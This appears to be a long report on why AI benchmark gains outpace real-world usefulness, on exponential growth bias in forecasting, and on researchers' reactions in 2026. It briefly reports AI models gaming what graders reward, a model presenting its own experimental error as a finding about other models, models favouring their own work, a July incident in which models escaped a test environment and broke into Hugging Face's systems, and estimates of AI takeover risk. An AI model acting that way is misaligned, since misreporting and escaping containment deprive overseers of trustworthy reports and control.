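For a one-hour job that takes 15 minutes to check, a model that succeeds half the time cuts the average to 45 minutes, if the user redoes the failures by hand. If the check takes 40 minutes, the same model raises the average to 70 minutes. Even a 99% success rate only brings it down to about 41 minutes. A model can therefore go from 50% to nearly perfect on a benchmark and still save its user only about a third of the time the job takes by hand, unless people find a quicker way to check or skip the check.

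Most jobs also have many requirements, and the result must meet all of them to be acceptable. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 84% of the time meets all 20 only 3% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it meets all 20 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. So a model's usefulness can stay low for years while its benchmark scores climb, and then rise quickly.

Missing context makes this worse. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of multi-week projects whose details are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be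 found only by combining several sources. Catching those mistakes takes a lot of work because the checker has to read the same sources.

Goals in real work can also be unclear. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which may differ from what the user wanted.

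### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a code change for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. In March 2026, METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The changes came from five models, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

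Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even then, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

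Some of those changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that result weakens if METR includes only the best model of each period.

METR doesn't take this as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and revise. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now several generations old.

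### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested newer models on the work of its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

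*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) measured the share of Epoch AI's requirements for human work that AI models met. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, a level at which a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and anyone who read only the conclusions would have missed the mistake.

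The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although their ECI scores are about the same. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to have them check the work.

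Eleven tasks from one small organisation are a narrow sample. But if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points between them, while OpenAI's did not change. Epoch AI has also removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect economic effects to grow as models reach this level on more tasks.

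### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam makes the most direct comparison between benchmarks and AI research. AI completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimated benchmark horizons from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that each five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times the task lengths at those companies.

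Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applies at OpenAI, everything else that makes real work harder accounts for the remaining factor of only about 2 to 7.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If task lengths at OpenAI double every 3.5 months, like METR's recent horizons, they will reach nine hours in about a year and a half. At the older seven-month rate, it would take three years. Naam doubts they will reach nine hours on either schedule, because task lengths at OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

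OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On METR's logistic curve, with β = 0.6, that rise equals about 1.75 doublings of the time horizon, or one every four months. The 50% horizon would now be a little over two hours, eight or nine times Naam's 80% figure, whereas the 50% and 80% horizons differ fivefold on METR's tasks. These rough numbers suggest that AI is getting better at hard tasks about as quickly in real work as on benchmarks, but still fails at too many easy ones.

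### Whether developers work faster

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time METR (2026) found that AI cut the original developers' working time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, and the interval also included zero.

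These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving drops to 14%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people further. It considers the new data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

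People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needs.

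Even the estimates of value may be inflated. METR's own staff, who know how inaccurate the developers' estimates were in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. By their estimates, the value of their work rose by about half in the first year, while the time horizon grew roughly tenfold on METR's recent trend.

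### Long projects and famous proofs

Some results from 2026 go far beyond what a 16-minute task would suggest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. The operating system boots on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, file storage, windows and installer.

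In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, describes asking Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Given a single prompt, Fable used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the device, and wrote six games for it. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

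The most striking results are in mathematics. By August, AI had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimization problems. Later that month, the AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the proof was machine-checked. In November, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

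Mathematics avoids most of the difficulties of office work. A conjecture states exactly what someone has to prove, and software can check a formal proof with little effort, so the model does not have to be reliable. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof. The same model would be much less useful to an employer who had to check all 300 attempts by hand.

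### Whether discoveries have become more frequent

Individual successes don't show how quickly a whole field is moving. METR's August study of public discoveries found the largest change in software security. The table compares reported flaws in four sources, and its growth column assumes that each source's rate stays the same for the rest of 2026.

| Source | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, to date shown | Yearly rate ÷ 2025 total | Marked as AI-assisted |
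|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 | 1.3% |

AI may have contributed to many of the unmarked discoveries, but people have also spent much more on looking for flaws. The consequences have grown less than the number of reported flaws. METR cites the security company VulnCheck, which recorded 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the increase in exploited flaws may still catch up.

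The evidence from mathematics was weaker in August. Submissions of new combinatorics papers had doubled between January and July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. A list of 100 open problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green gives a better baseline. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of them, just under two a year. Between December 2025 and mid-August, people and AI solved two more and half of another. Even if the half counts as a whole, the chance of three or more solutions in that time at the old rate would be about 11%.

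The Riemann hypothesis now makes METR's August verdict that mathematics had sped up "somewhat" look too cautious, although a handful of famous solutions cannot establish a new rate. The problem is on David Hilbert's list from 1900, Stephen Smale's from 1998 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one in 26 years.

METR found no clear change in any of seven long-running records of progress in optimization, although AI ought to do well at such work because the goals are clear and software measures the results. One record comes from a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen by an estimated factor of 700 since 2019, including progress from before the competition began, and the five contributions credited to AI made up a fairly small part of that. The chess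 program Stockfish has kept improving at its usual pace with almost no help from AI. METR calls the result a puzzle. One possible explanation is secrecy at the companies, and another is that these problems are harder for AI.

### What output per hour can reveal

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

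How surprising this is depends on how many people benefit from AI. Suppose workers like those in METR's survey do 5% of all work by value, and their output really rose from 1.3 to 2 times what it would be without AI. Their gains would add about 3.4% to national output per hour in a year, which would be hard to miss. If they do only 1% of the work, the addition is 0.7%, which is small enough to be hidden by the usual fluctuations.

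Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted an ordinary figure for productivity growth. They expect organisations to take decades to adapt, so weak growth could continue into the 2040s without contradicting them. One ordinary year is therefore little evidence in their favour.

People who expect a steady rise to a threshold allow a shorter delay. Schrittwieser predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. If he meant complete pieces of work, Epoch AI's results are a bad sign for that forecast. If the gap at OpenAI is only a delay of five doublings, reliability there should reach today's benchmark level between spring 2028 and autumn 2029, and productivity should pick up within a few years after that. Growth still near 2% in the mid-2030s would be strong evidence against this reading.

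A feedback loop in AI research could begin before the wider economy changes. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human researchers inside the AI companies in 2027, which leaves little time for delay. If OpenAI's 16-minute tasks double in length every 3.5 months from October 2026, they will be just over four hours long by December 2027. The forecast therefore requires much faster growth, or a way to divide research into short pieces that are easy to check.

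## How well people and forecasters judge exponential growth

Forecasters such as Lifland use calculation to extend growth curves, but most people judge the pace of AI by intuition. Intuitive guesses about exponential growth tend to be far too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. People who expect AI to reach a threshold early often use this bias to explain why others are calm, so it matters whether the bias affects judgments about AI and whether professional forecasters share it.

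### Extending a series by intuition

In the classic experiment, published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a growing quantity such as pollution (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, for example) and asked what it would reach five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants' estimates were less than half the correct value, and two thirds were less than a tenth of it.

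*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes participants' answers with a simple model in which people correctly multiply by a constant factor at each step, but the factor is too small. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were α × e^(βb), with α close to 1 and β usually below 0.2. In the example, b is 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and reaches about 400.

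Extra data made the guesses worse. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same curves with three, five or seven points marked. Students who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three, probably because people judge growth from the first few differences. With three points, the series jumps from 3 to 20, while with seven it starts 3, 5, 10. People who follow every new AI model may underestimate the trend in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

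The instructions in that experiment said that growth would continue uninhibited, so a low answer was an error. Nobody can guarantee this for AI, so someone who guesses low may have the bias or may expect an S-curve. We can't tell which from the guess alone.

### Loans and savings

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. If someone answers $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35%, higher than the obvious guess of 20%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

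Stango and Zinman, in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, report that when loan payments implied a 50% annual interest rate, the typical consumer guessed about 30 percentage points too low. Households with a larger bias borrowed more, saved less and benefited more from financial advice, after allowing for many other household characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, report that such households also had lower net worth, though not more long-term debt relative to their income.

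These findings suggest that the bias is costly outside the laboratory, but the measure of bias is indirect. In the $1,200 example, most of the error comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks, which has little to do with compounding. The surveys also cannot show that the bias caused the lower savings.

### Infections in March 2020

The early Covid-19 pandemic provided a more direct test. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020 while infections were rising steeply.

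In their first study, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because their estimates rose almost linearly while actual cases grew exponentially. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

In the second study, researchers told half the participants that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates became more accurate, and they supported social distancing more than the control group did (p = 0.019).

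In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half reached their prediction in five three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). The higher estimates statistically accounted for the extra support. The difference in support is unlikely to be due to chance, but a p-value doesn't measure how large it was.

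Working year by year made no difference in the earlier pollution experiments. But Lammers and colleagues told participants the doubling time, and each step covered exactly one doubling. People seem to be able to apply a growth rate once they have it, and to go wrong mainly when estimating it from the data.

Later work supports this. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that a similar lesson reduced the bias in Germany and raised approval of distancing rules. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* described the same outbreak, starting from 974 cases, to one group as growing by 9% a day and to another as doubling every eight days. Either way, the total reaches a million after about 80 days. People made smaller errors when given the doubling time, but knowing about the bias did not prevent it.

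The extrapolation that participants learned to make was a good reason to act, but it greatly overestimated the number of cases. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March. Five more doublings would have brought the total to 6.4 million by mid-April, about ten times the number recorded. The recorded total was lower partly because people stayed at home.

### Experiments on AI itself

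There seems to be no published experiment in which people extended a series of AI results and researchers compared their answers with what happened. The closest is *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation in business administration that reports six studies.

In September 2017, Meikle asked Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks. For four tasks that AI had already done, including beating a professional at poker, the median answers were between 2020 and 2030. This shows that people had not kept up with news about AI, but it does not show that they had misjudged a growth rate, since they were not given one.

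In the study of growth rates, participants guessed how much a $1 bank deposit would become after 20 years. At 10% interest, 61% of them guessed too low, and when the money doubled every year, 92% did. Meikle infers that people will misjudge AI for the same reason, but the experiment did not test this.

When Meikle asked about future AI, the public didn't appear to expect slower progress than experts did, contrary to the prediction. Ordinary people's median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical human was 2040, while experts had said 2045. For a computer passing as human in an hour-long written conversation (a Turing test), the public's date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The comparison isn't exact because the experts had answered several years earlier.

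Another study found evidence of wishful thinking. Participants chose figures for how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how fast computers were improving, then saw the result they implied. For example, if humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and computers improved by 50% a year, computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. A second group compared computers with chimpanzees instead. Among people who had chosen high growth rates, those in the human group agreed less with the result, averaging 4.31 out of 7, than those in the chimpanzee group, who averaged 4.89.

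The difference suggests that people resist a conclusion they dislike even when it follows from their own assumptions. But both groups agreed only mildly, and a person could sensibly reject the figure because they doubt that computers will keep improving by 50% a year for half a century.

The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. The sample question measures how positive people feel about a future in which AI equals human intelligence, not what they forecast. Meikle and Bryan Bonner published a version of this work in 2024.

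### Whether AI resembles Covid-19 in early 2020

Schrittwieser's comparison with the first weeks of Covid-19 suggests that anyone who could read a chart should have foreseen how far the virus would spread. A chart was enough in that case because people knew what caused the growth. If each infected person infects two others and this takes five days, new infections double every five days. The same mechanism eventually stops the growth, because once half the population is immune, each infected person infects only one other.

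AI progress depends on spending, chips, data and ideas, none of which sets a fixed doubling time. It also has no equivalent of a population whose size would show where growth must stop.

AI capability also has no natural unit. Epidemiologists missed many infections in March 2020, but they knew what they were trying to count, and twice as many cases meant roughly twice as many patients needing hospital beds. The same AI models can show linear progress on the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon, and doubling the time horizon has no fixed consequence.

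The time horizon may even stop being a useful unit. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a February 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that large projects are often collections of smaller ones. A team can divide a year of software work into pieces that take a week or two, though it can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, groups of AI agents might make steady progress on projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project well takes someone who understands all of it.

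The analogy works better as an argument about timing, because in both cases protective measures take time to prepare and waiting for visible harm can mean starting too late. That justifies preparing for rapid AI progress, but not being confident that it will continue.

People also accuse their opponents of this bias, which makes it easy to skip the question of which curve is right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* cites the S-curve paper by Ge and colleagues as an amusing case of "exponential blindness", because OpenAI and Anthropic released strong new models on the same day. The paper's forecast did fail, but Ge and colleagues had fitted an explicit curve to METR's data rather than guessing by intuition, and the problem was their choice of error measure. METR also did not publish its result for the new Claude model until fifteen days after the model's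 release.

### What AI researchers have predicted

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run three surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 2,778 responses from October 2023, almost four times as many as in 2022. The surveys asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and about machines that can do the same for every occupation.

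| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of machines better at every task | Year with a 50% chance of machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the answers to the two questions are about 70 years apart, even though the questions describe almost the same event. The answers also depend on how the survey asks about probability. For the first milestone, people who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. Because these differences are so large, a single date from such a survey means little on its own.

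Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative. The date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016. As a group, they had moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Forecasts from the same kind of expert can therefore shift by more than a decade in either direction within a few years.

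*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an older pattern called moving horizon bias, in which forecasters predict that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this pattern is limited, and the AI Impacts results do not fit it well. In those results, the expected wait was about 45 years in 2016 and 24 years in 2023, so it shrank by about three years for each year that passed.

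Researchers have done better on specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 predictions after the release of ChatGPT and concluded that, overall, they were "just right". AI had begun writing school essays but could not yet fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds. Still, respondents in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, a sign that the earlier forecasts were optimistic. Some of the later dates may reflect ignorance of what AI could already do rather than caution, because Grace and colleagues kept every task on the list even if AI had arguably done it.

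Short-term forecasts have been even more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. The typical respondent resembled a junior AI professional who expects machines to surpass people by 2040. The results show that people who expect drastic change can still make sober short-term forecasts, though getting one year right does not validate the 2040 date.

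In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. About a year later, AI helped solve one of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The result counts heavily against the low estimates. It does less to vindicate the high ones, since most of those experts had allowed up to fifteen years.

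Summaries of forecasts can also be wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report on a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 after a reader criticized it. The report had presented 23% as the average expert's probability for the scenario. Experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched it, which could happen even if everyone thought the scenario itself unlikely.

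The institute also worked with METR on a pilot study of what would happen if AI progress became three times as fast. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) defined this as faster growth in effective compute, but some participants seem to have understood the phrase differently.

### Forecasts that events overtook

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra chose a median of 24 in case growth had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

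Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast of 24 hours by December was much too conservative. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Although 12 hours was still below the forecast, ten months remained. The horizon would grow to 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, and to 87 hours if it doubled every three and a half. Cotra now guessed it would exceed 100 hours.

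Nobody can confirm Cotra's new guess because, as she had expected, METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 also went as low as 5.3 hours, so her January forecast might have been fine judging by that measurement alone. She changed her mind because of the pattern of solved tasks and projects such as a web browser that AI agents had written.

In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was too high, though after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. As of early December, people still do essential parts of the research. Her forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would not take over, so this is little evidence of whether she or her critics were better calibrated.

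The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their timelines both later and earlier. Their scenario, published in April 2025, placed an intelligence explosion in 2027. They later expected it to take longer, and until November 2026 Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was around 2030. METR's report on Anthropic then led him to move that date to 2027. If the report is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months ahead of the original scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one in the recent data at only about 4%.

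New evidence can justify a large revision to a forecast, but Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions came too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and METR's findings should not have surprised anyone who believed the companies. If one report moves a forecast by three years, the old date was probably less certain than it looked, and the new one may be too.

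Some forecasts have been too early. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell claimed to be more pessimistic than most experts and answered "2025 or 2030." The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. The year 2025 has passed, and people still drive most of the miles. Driving on every road in any weather is harder than the prototypes suggested, and cars take years to replace even after the software works.

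### Why people inside AI companies can misjudge

Staff at AI companies use models the public has not seen, so they may notice a change months before anyone else, but they are not necessarily good at measuring it. When Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, METR treated the estimate as very weak evidence.

Such estimates can be very wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had cut their working time by about a fifth, when it had lengthened it by about a fifth. They believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were really working 0.84 times as fast, an error of a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their true figure would be about 8. The trial alone is therefore a reason to distrust their number, since the error may not stay the same size as the tools improve, but not a reason to think their gain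 is small.

People have to imagine doing the same work without AI to estimate how many times more productive it makes them. The developers in the trial had recently worked both with and without it. Many researchers now use AI all day, which makes it harder to remember how long a job used to take, or to guess how long a new kind of job would take without AI.

When people estimate how much AI speeds up their work, they may also count low-value extras that AI makes quick to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish in one day work that would have taken 12 days by hand. If eight of those 12 days would have gone to extras, and a day of extras is worth a quarter as much as a day of core work, the total is worth six days of core work (four plus two). The researcher worked 12 times as fast but produced six times as much value as in a day of core work by hand.

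Question wording can matter as much here as in surveys about dates. When OpenAI asked its research staff how many colleagues they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer implied a gain of about 1.7. The companies, models and jobs differ, but probably not enough to explain a sevenfold gap. Asking about giving up colleagues makes people think about what the agents cannot do.

Beliefs and interests may also raise the estimates. People who join an AI company are more likely than most to expect rapid progress, and many own shares in the company. But familiarity with the work can also lower estimates. Meikle suggests that experts gave later dates than the public because they knew how many technical problems remained. Lammers and colleagues cite experiments in which even people with stronger mathematical skills underestimated exponential growth.

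Changes in staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity might be more reliable than the estimates themselves. The average estimate at Anthropic rose from 4 in March to 12 in October. If people exaggerated by the same factor both times, their productivity did triple. But the polls were informal, and the error may have grown as people's memories of working without AI faded. Asking the same people the same question each month, and timing a few of their tasks without AI, would help to distinguish a real gain from a growing error.

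## How researchers react to the sense of an approaching threshold

Researchers have reacted to the pace of AI progress in 2026 with fear, excitement, protest, grief and doubt. Most of the evidence is anecdotal. It comes from posts, interviews and resignations, which show how particular people feel but not how many of their colleagues feel the same. One interview study and one open letter come closer to measuring how common these reactions are, though neither used a random sample.

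### Alarm in November

The starkest warnings came in the two weeks after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", and Lifland feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, and then want governments to reach an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably pursue the goals people intend. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

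Cotra called METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She ranked them well above an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Christiano fears an AI takeover. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of one in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence also assumes that nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, then by these figures a superintelligence built in such a rush would take over more than 30% of the time. That fits the "coin flip" odds he gave in his lectures for AI built in the fastest and easiest way. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the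 room. When the podcaster Rob Wiblin introduced the lectures, he begged listeners to take jobs working on the problem.

Mowshowitz shares the worry but fears that others are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and wants plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected the two to argue but found that they agreed on a great deal. Both thought that even the lower figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

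Mother Jones describes the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 as an outlier, even among people who fear extreme risks. Most of them expect such dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

### Excitement

Other researchers welcome the same prospect. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity." According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, he began handing over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He plans to focus on the future of artificial general intelligence.

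Google announced at the same time that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other senior researchers were leaving to found Discovery Loop. The start-up aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it, and will first use its system to improve its own AI. Google is providing backing and computing power. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity had already begun and that he had been waiting for it his whole life.

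Changing jobs is a bigger commitment than making a remark on a podcast, so it is better evidence of what someone believes. But Discovery Loop could succeed even if AI research becomes only partly automated and then improves at a steady pace. Its founding shows that experienced researchers think automation is feasible, which is a weaker belief than expecting runaway progress.

"Singularity" is also now used in a weaker sense. Vinge meant a point beyond which people could no longer predict events. Axios defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which a modest speed-up would satisfy.

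### Protest inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

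The signatures soon reached 1,171. Signers included Amodei, Kaplan and Clark from Anthropic, Pachocki and Chief Research Officer Mark Chen from OpenAI, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Schrittwieser and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also signed.

The staff had asked for the means to slow AI development later if necessary, but Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks that asking only for the means allowed people to sign even if they doubted that anyone needed to intervene yet.

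The signatories' comments support him. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

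The number of signatures therefore measures support for preparation, but not how many people expect a threshold soon or what share of the workforce agrees. If 5,000 employees had considered signing, the 1,171 who signed would be 23% of them, compared with 2% if 50,000 had considered it.

Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

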